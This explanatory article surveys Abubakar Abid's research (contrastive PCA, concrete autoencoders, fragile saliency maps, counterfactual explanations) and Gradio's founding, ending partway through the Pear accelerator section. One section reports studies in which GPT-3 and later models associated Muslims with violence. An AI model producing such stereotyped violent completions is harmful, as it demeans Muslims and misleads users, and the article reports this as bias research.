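# Abubakar Abid: Stanford research, Gradio and Hugging Face

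## Education and the search for patterns in biomedical data

Abubakar Abid is a machine learning researcher and a co-founder of Gradio, an open-source Python library that creates a web page for a machine learning model so that people who do not program can try it. Such a model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. Abid earned a bachelor's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015 and a master's there in 2016, then completed a PhD at Stanford University under James Zou in 2021. Gradio began in 2019, during his PhD. Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing models and datasets, bought Gradio in December 2021, and Abid went on to lead it there.

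Abid's early work was in medical hardware. Abid's first degree was in electrical engineering and computer science, according to Stanford News' *Seven students with Stanford affiliations awarded 2016 Soros Fellowships for New Americans* (2016). For a master's under Giovanni Traverso, Abid designed a capsule-sized device meant to sit in the stomach for weeks and draw its power from a transmitter outside the body (Abid, 2016, *Ingestible electronics without batteries*). Radio waves at around 1 GHz crossed 5 to 6 cm of tissue best, but when Abid tested the antennas in pig stomach tissue, they picked up only about three parts in 100,000 of the transmitted power. *Wireless Power Transfer to Millimeter-Sized Gastrointestinal Electronics Validated in a Swine Model* (Abid, O'Brien and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to pigs. Abid told MIT News that such devices might track core body temperature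 or micronutrient levels over long periods.

Abid's second line of work at MIT was on capnography, the measurement of carbon dioxide in exhaled breath. In *Model-Based Estimation of Respiratory Parameters from Capnography* (2017), Abid, Mieloszyk and colleagues modelled the lungs as a single chamber and derived a formula for the carbon dioxide curve of one exhalation. The numbers they got by fitting it include the share of each breath that takes no part in gas exchange and the speed at which the lungs empty. They used only these two to build a classifier to tell healthy people from people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They fitted the classifier on five subjects from each group and tested it on the other 36. It scored 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5, meaning that it would rank a random patient as more likely to have COPD than a random healthy subject about 99% of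 the time.

In that small study, the ten subjects are the training data and the 36 are the test data. Researchers keep the two apart because a model can do well on people it has already seen by memorising them. Every subject came with a diagnosis, which makes this supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, the data has no such labels, and the analyst looks for structure in it, such as groups of patients that nobody has named yet. The results are harder to score because there are no known answers to compare them with. A fixed set of examples that many researchers use to score their models is called a benchmark.

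A high test score, though, is a statement about people who resemble the test subjects. Distribution shift is the name for a difference between the data a model learned from and was tested on and the data it meets in use. Someone with heart failure who breathed into this machine would still come out as either "healthy" or "COPD", because the classifier has no third answer. (The list of publications that Abid keeps online includes a 2018 paper, with Ekin Karasan as first author, on telling those two diseases apart.)

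Abid planned to develop more ingestible devices at Stanford. From 2017 on, however, much of his published work was on machine learning, including neural networks for analyzing DNA, regression on data whose labels are no longer matched to their measurements, and the methods used in his thesis. He submitted the thesis, *Two frameworks for reliable machine learning in biology and medicine* (Abid, 2021), to the Department of Electrical Engineering, with Zou as supervisor and Thomas Montine, David Tse and Tsachy Weissman on the committee. It starts from the premise that "even models with good test performance often fail in unpredictable ways" when used in real settings.

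The supervised half of the thesis presents Gradio as a way to try models interactively on real-world data, along with a method of explaining a model's output that helps to debug it. The unsupervised half is about contrastive datasets, which are pairs made up of a dataset of interest and another for comparison. "Reliable" means different things in the two halves. The concern with Gradio is that a model will perform poorly in use. Contrastive datasets may offer no answers to check, and an analyst could find a real pattern that is not the relevant one.

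### Contrastive principal component analysis

The standard way to look at data with many variables is principal component analysis (PCA). If a laboratory measures 77 proteins in each of several hundred samples, each sample is a point in 77 dimensions, too many to plot. PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and plots the samples along those two directions. If C is the covariance matrix (a table of how much each variable varies and how much each pair varies together) and v is a vector of length one, the variance along v is vᵀCv. The v that maximises this variance is the top eigenvector of C.

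The trouble is that the greatest spread is often boring. In a dataset of cancer patients it may reflect sex or ancestry, and the subtypes of cancer that the researcher cares about may be a much smaller effect underneath. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, published a remedy in *Nature Communications*; the other authors were Vivek Bagaria and Zou. The analyst supplies a second dataset, the background, which has the boring variation but not the interesting kind. Healthy people of similar sex and ancestry would do. The method then looks for the direction v that maximises

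vᵀC_target v − α vᵀC_background v

where α, a number the analyst can turn up or down, sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. The solutions are the top eigenvectors of C_target − αC_background, so a single run costs about as much as ordinary PCA.

For example, two uncorrelated variables might have variances of 10 and 4 in the target data and 9 and 1 in the background data. PCA uses only the target data, so it picks the first variable. With α = 1, the contrastive scores are 10 − 9 = 1 and 4 − 1 = 3. The contrastive method therefore picks the second variable, which is unusually noisy in the target, over the first, which is noisy in both datasets.

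The method looks for extra variation within the target dataset and does not sort samples into target and background. It first subtracts each dataset's own average, so a protein that is merely higher in one dataset than in the other does not affect the result. In *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, a 2025 review of the field, Hawke, Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to a 2013 paper by Zou and others, which subtracted background statistics in a similar way for a different purpose.

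The 2018 paper's first experiment used protein levels from mice that had received electric shocks. Some of these mice had a mouse counterpart of Down syndrome. According to an earlier preprint by Abid, Zhang and colleagues, *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017), the target data had 270 samples and the background data had 135, with 77 proteins measured. The researchers hid the Down syndrome labels from the method and used them only to check the result. On a PCA plot, mice with and without the syndrome were mixed together. With unshocked control mice as background, the contrastive plot showed two groups, one of mice without the syndrome and one mostly of mice with it. Eight other techniques did not separate the mice as well.

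The result clearly shows that the method finds hidden groups, but it is weaker evidence about what the shocks did. Hawke and colleagues, who reran the comparison with several methods, take the separation to suggest that shocks affect the two sorts of mice through different mechanisms. But they also note that none of the background mice had the syndrome. Any protein difference that comes with the syndrome, with or without shocks, would therefore be missing from the background and remain after the subtraction.

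The ancestry experiment has a better outside check, the map of Mexico. The target was genetic data on 241 people from five Mexican states, with about three million variants per person. PCA on such data mostly arranges people by their proportions of European and Native American ancestry, which hides geographic differences within Mexico. Geneticists usually get around this by removing variants of European origin, which requires knowing where the variants came from. Abid and colleagues instead used a background of 507 people from Mexico and Europe, in which the European/Native American difference dominates. People from the same state then appeared closer together, and the two groups furthest apart were the Sonorans and the Maya of Yucatán, who are also the furthest apart on the map. The method had no access to the map, so the agreement is evidence that the pattern is real. The researchers acknowledged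 that a specialist ancestry algorithm might do better, but theirs was meant to be general.

### The choice of α and of the background

Everything so far assumes a sensible α. A third variable, with a variance of 0.1 in the target and 0.01 in the background, shows how much the result depends on that choice.

| Variable | Target variance | Background variance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 5 | Target ÷ background |
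|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | −35 | 1.1 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 10 |

The top direction in contrastive PCA depends on α. At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA. As α grows, low variance in the background counts for more relative to high variance in the target, until the method favours variables that hardly vary at all. Abid and colleagues proved that the top directions found by sweeping α are exactly those for which no other direction has at least as much target variance, no more background variance, and is strictly better on at least one. A sweep therefore covers the reasonable candidates but does not choose among them.

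Their software instead narrows the choice of α. It runs the method at 40 values of α, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1,000, and each run yields a two-dimensional plane through the data. The software then groups planes at small angles to one another, takes the most central plane from each group, and shows the analyst a handful of scatterplots to choose from by eye.

Choosing α by eye can go wrong, as de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) found with photographs of faces in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*. The target was happy and angry faces and the background was neutral faces of the same people, so the plot should have separated the faces by expression. The automatic procedure returned α = 0.2 and α = 1.7. The plot at 1.7 separated happy from angry faces, but the plot at 0.2 separated people by skin colour,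 which the background should have cancelled out. The clusters were cleaner at 0.2, so an analyst without labels would reasonably have chosen the wrong plot. In one of their simulations, α = 2.6 gave the right answer while 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the problem to finite samples. Estimates of variance are noisy, especially where the variance is large, so when one variance is simply subtracted from the other, sampling error in a high-variance variable can look like a real effect in a low-variance one. They divide the difference by the total variance in both datasets, which removes the need for α. Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I*, prefer the plain ratio of target to background variance and show that Abid's formula is a rough approximation to it. On the mouse data, the ratio gave a single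 plot that separated the two kinds of mice, while the original software gave four plots at four values of α and no guidance on which to trust. On 10,000 samples with 1,000 variables, the ratio took a few seconds to compute, compared with almost two minutes for the original method.

Carilli and colleagues also report a simulated case in which the original method fails at every α tried. They ran the software on its default settings, which returned results at α values of 0, 0.28, 5.99 and 129.15. The value that worked for the faces lies between 0.28 and 5.99, a range these results skip. The failure may therefore be due as much to the automatic selection of α as to the formula.

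The ratio also has problems. In the last column of the table, it picks the third variable, which barely varies in either dataset. If the background variance were zero, the ratio would require dividing by zero, and a similar problem arises whenever the background has fewer samples than variables, which is common in genetics. De Oliveira and colleagues drop the directions with no variance. Carilli and colleagues add a small constant to the background, but someone has to choose that constant. This is still better than having to choose between four plots. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, have since extended the ratio to spatial data and to data in the form of curves.

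No value of α can make up for a poorly chosen background. If the background lacks the uninteresting variation, the subtraction leaves that variation in the result, and if it contains the pattern of interest, the subtraction removes that pattern too. The background does not have to match the target exactly. When Abid and colleagues hid handwritten digits in pictures of grass, pictures of sky and other pictures of grass worked about equally well as backgrounds, because pixels vary together in similar ways in both. But Hawke and colleagues warn that a background with variation the target does not share can confound the comparison.

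Park and colleagues published a test for that last problem, BasCoD, in 2025. As Hawke and colleagues describe it, BasCoD estimates the main directions of variation in the target and in each candidate background, and rejects a candidate with any directions outside the target's. A background identical to the target would pass, but a test that Hawke and co-workers introduced in 2024 covers that case by checking whether the target has any direction of its own. Neither test would flag the mouse experiment, where the background lacked the syndrome altogether, because the result looks just like a genuine discovery unless someone knows how the experiment was set up.

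Accounts differ on how widely the method is used. De Oliveira and colleagues wrote that it "has seen little adoption" and attributed this to α, while Carilli and colleagues call it popular. Hawke and colleagues list eleven later methods in the same family and describe the mouse data as a widely used benchmark for them. Perhaps the idea has caught on more among people who design methods than among biologists with data to analyse. Abid developed a version for time series in 2018 and, with Zou, one built on neural networks in 2019. The neural version describes each target sample by two sets of numbers, one for what it shares with the background and one for what it does not, and forces the second set to zero for background samples.

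### Concrete autoencoders

A principal component, contrastive or not, combines all the variables, so a laboratory must measure every one of them to compute it. *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction* (Abid, Balin and Zou, 2019) presents a neural network that learns to select a small number of variables and reconstruct the full set from them. Each slot in the network's first layer starts as a random, shifting blend of all the inputs and settles on a single input as a setting called the temperature falls from 10 to 0.01 during training. The selection is gradual because the network gets stuck with poor choices if it selects inputs at once. The main trial used the activity of 10,463 genes in 112,171 samples. Experts had already picked 943 "landmark" genes that laboratories could measure to estimate the rest. The network chose its own 943, only 90 of which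 were on the experts' list, and they gave about 3% less error on samples not used in training. With around 750 genes, a fifth fewer, it roughly matched the landmark set. On six smaller public datasets, with a simple linear reconstruction, it had the lowest error of the selection methods on five, though the margin was under 5% on three of those. On the sixth, a set of photographs of objects, two older methods had clearly lower error. The gene result matters most because the experts' list was a strong baseline and measuring fewer genes saves money.

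## Studies of how models fail

Besides finding patterns in data, Abid and Zou studied trained models from 2017 on, starting with whether the explanations that researchers attach to a model's answers are reliable.

### Fragile saliency maps

When a neural network labels a pathology slide as malignant, researchers often try to explain the label with a saliency map, a picture showing which parts of the image most influenced the output. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that changes too small to notice can transform an image's saliency map without changing its label. Abid and Amirata Ghorbani, who were both in Stanford's electrical engineering department, contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. They also worked together on neural networks for DNA.

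The simplest saliency maps come from gradients. The network gives every possible label a score, and calculus gives the rate at which the winning score S would change if pixel j became slightly brighter. The importance of pixel j is the size of that rate as a share of the total:

importance of pixel j = |∂S/∂xⱼ| ÷ Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A toy network with two pixels, a and b, illustrates the problem. Its score is whichever of the two is larger. When a = 0.51 and b = 0.50, a slight increase in a raises the score and a slight increase in b does not change it, so a has all the importance. If a falls by 0.01 and b rises by 0.01, the score is still 0.51, but b now has all the importance.

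Ghorbani and colleagues looked for changes like this in real photographs. They set a fixed limit on how much each pixel could change, then altered the image in 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map fastest. Among the resulting images that still got their original label, they kept the one whose map had changed most. Some attacks aimed to reduce the importance of the top pixels, others to move the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and others to shift the map towards a chosen region. In one case, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

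To measure the change, they compared the ranking of all the pixels before and after, and counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The main test used 512 photographs from the ImageNet collection that the network had labelled correctly. On both measures, the designed changes altered the maps far more than random noise did, yet they barely affected the network's confidence. Of the three kinds of map, those made with integrated gradients changed least in the main test. This method adds up gradients over a series of images between a reference image and the real one.

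Random noise also greatly changed which pixels ranked highest. When the researchers moved every pixel up or down by 8 at random (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same, so a low overlap does not mean that a person would see a different explanation. The researchers found that the distance the map's centre moved was a better guide to what people notice. The changes designed to shift the centre also looked the most dramatic.

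The same weakness affects explanations based on training examples instead of pixels. For a classifier of roses and sunflowers, the researchers ranked the training images by their influence on each answer. After a designed change to the input image, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average. In one example, the network became more confident that the image showed a sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

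The paper's explanation is that networks are non-linear and images have many pixels. In a linear model, every pixel's gradient is a fixed number, so the map cannot change. In any other model, a small change δ to the image changes the gradient by roughly Hδ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each pixel's gradient changes as each pixel changes. The number of pixels matters because small changes add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of 100 pixels, using equal-sized weights whose squares add up to 1, moving each pixel by ε can shift the sum by 10ε. With 10,000 pixels, the shift can be 100ε. As this would suggest, small images were harder to manipulate than large ones.

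The argument is incomplete because a single unit of this kind rescales every pixel's importance by the same factor, which leaves the map unchanged. Importance can move from one pixel to another only when a network combines several units, as real networks do.

Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that saliency maps are wrong. In the toy network, the map is correct both before the change, when only pixel a matters, and afterwards, when only pixel b does. The network itself switches abruptly. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to use the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

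Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the attack stronger and then proposed a defence. They could make the map match almost any picture, including an image of the text "this explanation was manipulated". They also kept the probabilities of all the labels nearly constant, not just that of the winning label. The attack worked on six explanation methods and four network designs.

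They explain the cause geometrically. All the images that get the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, moving a short distance along it keeps the score the same but greatly changes the gradient's direction. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that this change can be no more than the largest curvature times the distance moved. In the toy network, the surface is a right-angled corner, and the two images are on either side of it.

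Such corners come from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, and so have a kink at zero. The proposed remedy is to replace each ReLU, for the explanation only, with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

A smaller β makes the corner rounder and limits more tightly how far the map can move. With β = 1, the importance of a in the toy network drops from just over 50% to just under 50%, instead of from 100% to zero. On real images, values of β around 1 recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 copies per map. Someone who knows about the smoothing can still attack it directly, but with much less success. A smoothed map also describes a rounded-off copy of the network,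 which differs slightly from the network that made the prediction.

Recent work finds the same weakness in newer kinds of network. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, shifted the heatmaps of CLIP models, which match images with text, towards irrelevant parts of the picture without changing the prediction. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares explanation methods on convolutional networks, the older design, and on vision transformers, which handle an image as a set of patches. The Grad-CAM++ method has an instability score of 0.19 on the convolutional network and 17.18 on one of the transformers, although a handful of images account for much of the second figure. On another transformer, Grad-CAM++ is as stable as the method it is based on. Attention Rollout, a method made for transformers, scores only 0.09, but its maps are nearly flat,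 and a map that highlights nothing in particular can easily be stable.

Attempts to fix the problem still centre on curvature. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found that ordinary training can itself make explanations more robust, with almost no extra computation. They also proved that the gain often does not carry over to explanations based on softmax attention, the standard mechanism in transformers. Replacing softmax attention with another form restored the gain, but this requires changing the model being explained.

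### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

Even a stable saliency map only shows where to look. It might highlight the ground around a dog without showing that the problem was a lack of snow. The abstract of Abid's thesis does not name the thesis's debugging method, but it is almost certainly the one presented in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021). That paper dates from the same year as the thesis, has the same purpose and cites Gradio. Mert Yuksekgonul, of Stanford's computer science department, contributed equally with Abid, and the paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2022.

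A counterfactual explanation answers the question of what would have to be different for the model to give another answer. Here the differences are in concepts that people have words for. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a zebra that a network labels as an African hunting dog. The method works on it as follows:

1. The user builds a library of concepts. For ordinary photographs the researchers chose 170, such as stripes, snow, mirrors and blurriness, and collected about 100 images with each concept and 100 without it.
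2. The software passes these images through the network and records the numbers in the last layer before the output. For stripes, it finds the flat boundary that best separates images with stripes from images without them. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the direction of "more stripes". Two of the 170 concepts failed an accuracy check at this stage, and the researchers dropped them.
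3. The software records the same layer's numbers for the zebra, then adds some amount of each concept's direction and feeds the result to the rest of the network. It adjusts the amounts, step by step, to make "zebra" more probable.
4. A penalty on the amounts pushes most of them to zero, so that the explanation is short. There are also limits. The software cannot add a concept that the image already has, remove one that it lacks, or add more of a concept than the example images contain.
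5. The amounts that remain are the explanation. Stripes get a large positive score, and polka dots or "dogness" a negative one, so the network probably went wrong because the stripes were faint.

In symbols, b(x) is the layer's numbers for image x, cᵢ is the direction of concept i and wᵢ is the amount of it. The software minimises

error on the correct label at (b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ) + 0.1 Σ|wᵢ| + 0.01 ‖w‖

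where ‖w‖ is the overall length of the list of amounts. At no point does the software draw a zebra with bolder stripes. "More stripes" means only that the network's internal summary of the photograph has moved closer to its summaries of striped things.

To check the method's answers, Abid and colleagues planted faults in 20 models by training them on animal photographs in which one animal always appeared with the same thing, for example dogs always with snow. They then collected photographs that broke the pattern and that the model got wrong. On average, the method ranked the planted concept among its top three for 95% of these mistakes, compared with 73% for an earlier method, CoCoX. With models that had no planted fault, the figure was 4% on the same photographs. The 4% is the most persuasive result in the paper, because a method that merely listed whatever was missing from a picture would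 have scored just as well on the models without the fault.

A simpler version that tested one concept at a time reached 91%, so searching over all concepts together added little in this test. The limits in step 4 mattered more when dogs had appeared in training with either water or a bed. In that case, the simpler version attributed the error to a lack of water even for a photograph with water in it.

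The medical tests are less conclusive. One tested a model under distribution shift: it was trained to detect collapsed lungs in frontal chest X-rays from one hospital, then given side views from another. In all 150 mistakes examined, "lateral view" had the largest negative score. This is a good check on the method, but anyone looking at the X-rays could have spotted the problem. The other test used a model that classified 114 skin conditions. For allergic contact dermatitis, its training data had 259 images of the lightest skin and 24 of dark skin. In 23 of the 24 dark-skin test images that it got wrong, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative scores. This fits the imbalance in the data, but the model was right only 20% of the time overall, so it must have misclassified many images of light skin too.

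The method needs access to the model's internals but not its training data, and takes under 0.3 seconds per image. If the true cause of a mistake is missing from the library, the method tends to name something related. Abid and colleagues left it to later studies to test whether seeing these explanations helps people build better models. Researchers were still citing the method at the end of 2025, for instance in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*.

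### Anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3

An image classifier's mistakes are easy to count because it picks from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes free text, which can be harmful without being a mistake of that kind. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) studied GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Maheen Farooqi was in health sciences at McMaster University in Canada.

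The researchers had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions were violent. The share was 13–15% for Christians. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 5–15% for all the other groups. The violent completions varied in weapons and setting, which suggests that GPT-3 was not just repeating a few memorised headlines. In a separate analogy test, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time.

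A completion counted as violent if it contained any of a list of keywords, even as part of a longer word. This test is crude because the list included "shot", so it would count one of the paper's own sample completions, a story in which two men order shots of vodka. But the same test applied to every religion, so its crudeness is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Adding a positive sentence to the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working", reduced the share of violent completions from 66% to 46% across 50 adjectives. A further run with the six most effective adjectives brought it down to 20%, still above the figure for Christians. "Calm" had little effect, while "luxurious" worked well, apparently because it turned the story towards money. Abid and colleagues therefore doubted that this was a general solution.

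OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to produce InstructGPT. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the test on InstructGPT in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* and found few violent completions and only a weak anti-Muslim bias. Their counts are stricter because people also checked the completions that the keywords had flagged. When they replaced the religious labels with made-up names typical of each religion, however, violent completions became several times more common, and there was again a bias against Muslims. The version of ChatGPT they tested was much more biased than InstructGPT but less biased than the original GPT-3.

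*Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (2025) suggests that the association has outlasted GPT-3. It counts the internal features that prompts about each religion share with prompts about crime. Islam had the largest overlap in all five models tested. In Google's small Gemma-2-2b, Islam's overlap was 17% above the average for the five religions, while the others were 4–6% below. This overlap doesn't show that a model would write anything violent.

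In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two other models to write debates between a "modern" and a "stereotyped" group. In debates about terrorism, the models gave Arabs the stereotyped role at least 89% of the time. However, the instructions forced the models to choose some group, and Arabs are not the same group as Muslims. The result is better evidence of which group a model picks first than of how often it would bring up violence unprompted.

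The closest evidence on the models of 2026 is about religious conversion rather than violence. Israelsen and colleagues told 20 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another, and scored how encouraging the replies were. Every model treated some religions better than others. On average, the 20 models encouraged people to join Islam about as much as to leave it. But according to Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026), the researchers found a negative bias towards Muslims in Grok and a positive one in OpenAI's GPT.

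## Founding Gradio and selling it to Hugging Face

In early 2019, in the third year of his PhD, Abid and several labmates were working on a neural network that read ultrasound images of the heart. One of its tasks was to tell from a single video frame whether the patient had a pacemaker. The cardiologist on the project supplied new videos every month and got accuracy figures back, but had never used the model himself. Abid, Abdalla and colleagues (2019) report in *Gradio* that when the cardiologist got a link to the model, he uploaded an image that clearly showed a pacemaker, and the model found it. He then painted over the pacemaker and resubmitted the image, and the answer changed to "no pacemaker". He and the machine learning researcher both sighed audibly with relief.

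The cardiologist then tried harder images and painted over other regions for comparison. This control checked whether paint anywhere on an image could change the model's answer, which might also have explained the first change. The model mostly held up, but mirror images often confused it, and he flagged those for the researcher to investigate. He also asked for saliency maps on the page to help him choose what to paint over. Abid and colleagues thank Amirata Ghorbani and David Ouyang for taking part, so the researcher was presumably the same Ghorbani who had shown with Abid how fragile saliency maps are.

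Abid tells this story as the origin of Gradio, which is roughly right. In Hugging Face's (2021) announcement of the acquisition, he recalled struggling to share the model with a doctor who did not know Python. But the pacemaker was erased a little later, in a pilot study of Gradio, which already existed. The cardiologist had also developed the model with the researcher, so he was not an outsider.

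Abid later described the model as somewhat more accurate than the papers reported. The 2019 paper gives an AUC of 0.93 for identifying pacemakers; Abid's COPD classifier scored 0.99 on the same measure. In an April 2022 Practical AI interview, *Quick, beautiful web UIs for ML apps*, Abid remembered the pacemaker score as "like 95% AUC". In January 2024, Abid wrote under the username abidlabs that the model did as well as a cardiologist. The published version, *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms* (Ghorbani, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), lists Abid as an author and reports a pacemaker AUC of 0.89 on 337 patients the model had not seen. The 0.93 may come from an earlier version or from different patients. The 2020 paper does not compare the model with cardiologists at identifying pacemakers, and the correct answers came from physicians' own reports. The researchers acknowledged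 that the model did not surpass human assessment of the volume of the heart's main pumping chamber or the share of blood it ejects with each beat.

Even the 0.89 figure needs context. About 15% of the test patients, or 51 people, had a lead from a pacemaker or defibrillator. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.73, which is a kind of average of the share of leads the model found and the share of its alarms that were correct. If both shares were 73%, the model would have found 37 of the 51 leads, missed 14 and raised about 14 false alarms. It would then have been right for 92% of patients, compared with 85% for a program that always answered "no".

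### A web page from a Python function

Abid recruited three housemates, Ali Abdalla, Ali Abid and Dawood Khan, to help build the library. Gradio is short for "gradient input output". The team interviewed 12 machine learning researchers who worked with people in other fields, and based the design on their requests. The researchers wanted to use text, images and audio, and to keep their existing machine learning frameworks. They wanted to send colleagues a link without repackaging the model or uploading it to a server, and to let them crop, cover up or otherwise alter an input. They also asked for pages that would run on ordinary websites and inside notebooks, documents in which they write and run code piece by piece.

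All 12 interviewees built models, so the team learned of the needs of doctors and biologists second-hand. In the pilot, neither participant used the notebook feature. The cardiologist wanted ready-made images to try, which was not among the requirements from the interviews.

In a toy example in the style of the 2019 library, the "model" is a function that labels a restaurant review positive if it contains the word "good".

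```python
import gradio

def mood(review):
    return "positive" if "good" in review else "negative"

page = gradio.Interface(inputs="textbox", outputs="textbox",
                        model_type="pyfunc", model=mood)
page.launch(share=True)
```

The `inputs` and `outputs` settings determine what appears on the page, here a box to type in and a box for the answer. For the heart model, they would be an image and a label. The `model_type` setting marks `mood` as an ordinary Python function rather than a model from a framework the library supported directly. Later versions need only the function, the input and the output, as an example in Gradio's documentation shows.

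The last line opens the page, and `share=True` adds a public link. A page where anyone can give a model an input and see its output is called a demo. The model stays on the researcher's computer. When a visitor types a review, the text travels to that computer through an encrypted connection, `mood` runs, and the answer travels back. The visitor needs only a browser. But the link stops working when the researcher's computer is off, as Edem Gold pointed out in a freeCodeCamp tutorial.

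If the visitor types "not good at all", the answer is "positive". The visitor can then press a flag button to send the researcher the review, the wrong answer and an optional message. By 2022 these went into a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. The researcher can study the failures or add them to the training data.

Researchers could already make such pages before Gradio. Abid told Practical AI that doing so might have required a web framework, a hosting service, a database and some front-end programming. Ready-made tools also existed, but Abid and colleagues found them tied to one framework or one field. Gradio reduced the work enough that a researcher might show a model to a colleague halfway through a project, not just at the end.

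### Users and benchmarks

Abid's argument for doing so is that scores on fixed benchmarks hide failures that users soon find. The toy function would score 100% on a set of reviews if every positive one contained the word "good" and no negative one did, and whoever wrote it might well have collected such a set. Khan argued in a comment on the site Product Hunt that developers often don't notice a model's limits until after release, and that finding them takes a diverse group of testers.

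Abid gave Practical AI several examples. Leading image classifiers label a bride in Western dress "bride" or "ceremony", but often label a bride from Pakistan or India "costume" or "performance". Abid's younger sister, who had no background in machine learning, tried a demo that recognised handwritten digits. She drew a dot, got a seven, and said that the model should have declined to answer. A Stanford researcher had published a model that detected a disease from videos of intensive care patients, but when Abid suggested trying it in the clinic, she asked whether he was crazy.

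The brides are a good example of the cases users can add. A test set from the same source as the training data usually has the same gaps, which its makers have trouble seeing. Once someone thinks to include South Asian weddings, a benchmark will measure the problem better than any number of visitors to a web page.

Users can also change one part of an input and see how the output changes. Painting over a pacemaker, for example, shows whether the heart model recognises the pacemaker itself in that image or something that tends to accompany one, such as signs of a sicker heart. An ordinary test score doesn't show this. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the same check in the published paper and cite Gradio for it, but they don't say how many images they tried. A researcher could make the check more rigorous by covering the pacemaker in every test image, covering an equal area elsewhere as a control,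 and reporting how often each changed the answer. This would be much stronger evidence than one cardiologist trying out images for an afternoon.

User trials are a poor way to measure how often a model fails. Even if a model gets 20 randomly chosen images in a row right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The cardiologist didn't choose his images at random. He began with an easy case and later tried to make the model fail, so his early results would overstate its accuracy and his later ones would understate it. The flagged examples don't give an error rate either, because they record failures without counting successes. They may also do little to explain the failures, since the cardiologist usually left the message blank.

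Some failures can only be detected by measuring how often they occur. A single violent sentence from GPT-3 could be chance, so Abid's own study of the model's anti-Muslim bias relied on counts of such sentences.

My main doubt about the argument would be about trust, if a reader were to take the pilot as proof.

Abid told Practical AI that a demo can build trust in a good model and expose the faults of a bad one. The cardiologist became more confident in the model, but only after a short session with a few images. Judging by the published figures, the model may have been missing about one pacemaker in four, and a handful of clear images would be unlikely to reveal that. He also had little chance of learning how well it would work elsewhere, because its training and test images came from one type of ultrasound machine at one hospital. Abid and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied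 only one pair of users, and planned to measure trust in larger studies. A useful study would give people both good and bad models and check whether their trust rises only for the good ones.

The two kinds of testing work best in sequence. For example, once users find that the toy function gets "not good" wrong, the researcher can collect a few hundred reviews with negations and count the errors. Abid seems to want something similar. In the 2022 interview, Abid hoped for a public record of models' faults, like the issue lists programmers keep on GitHub, and said that Gradio could help discover the faults but not solve the whole problem.

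### Pear, the banks and open source

By June 2019, when the paper appeared, the housemates had a company, Gradio Inc., in Mountain View, California. That summer they joined PearX, a 14-week accelerator run by the venture capital firm Pear, with Zou as their adviser. Abid was still a doctoral student and later gave a talk about the experience, *Starting (and selling) a company during my PhD*.

Pear's account of the pitch differs from Abid's. Afrakhteh writes in *Looking back at PearX S19 alum Gradio's journey* that the founders came with an idea for speeding up data collection and labelling. Companies were spending $32 billion on this in 2019, and Pear saw Gradio as "the missing data valuation layer" that would help companies get the most out of their data.

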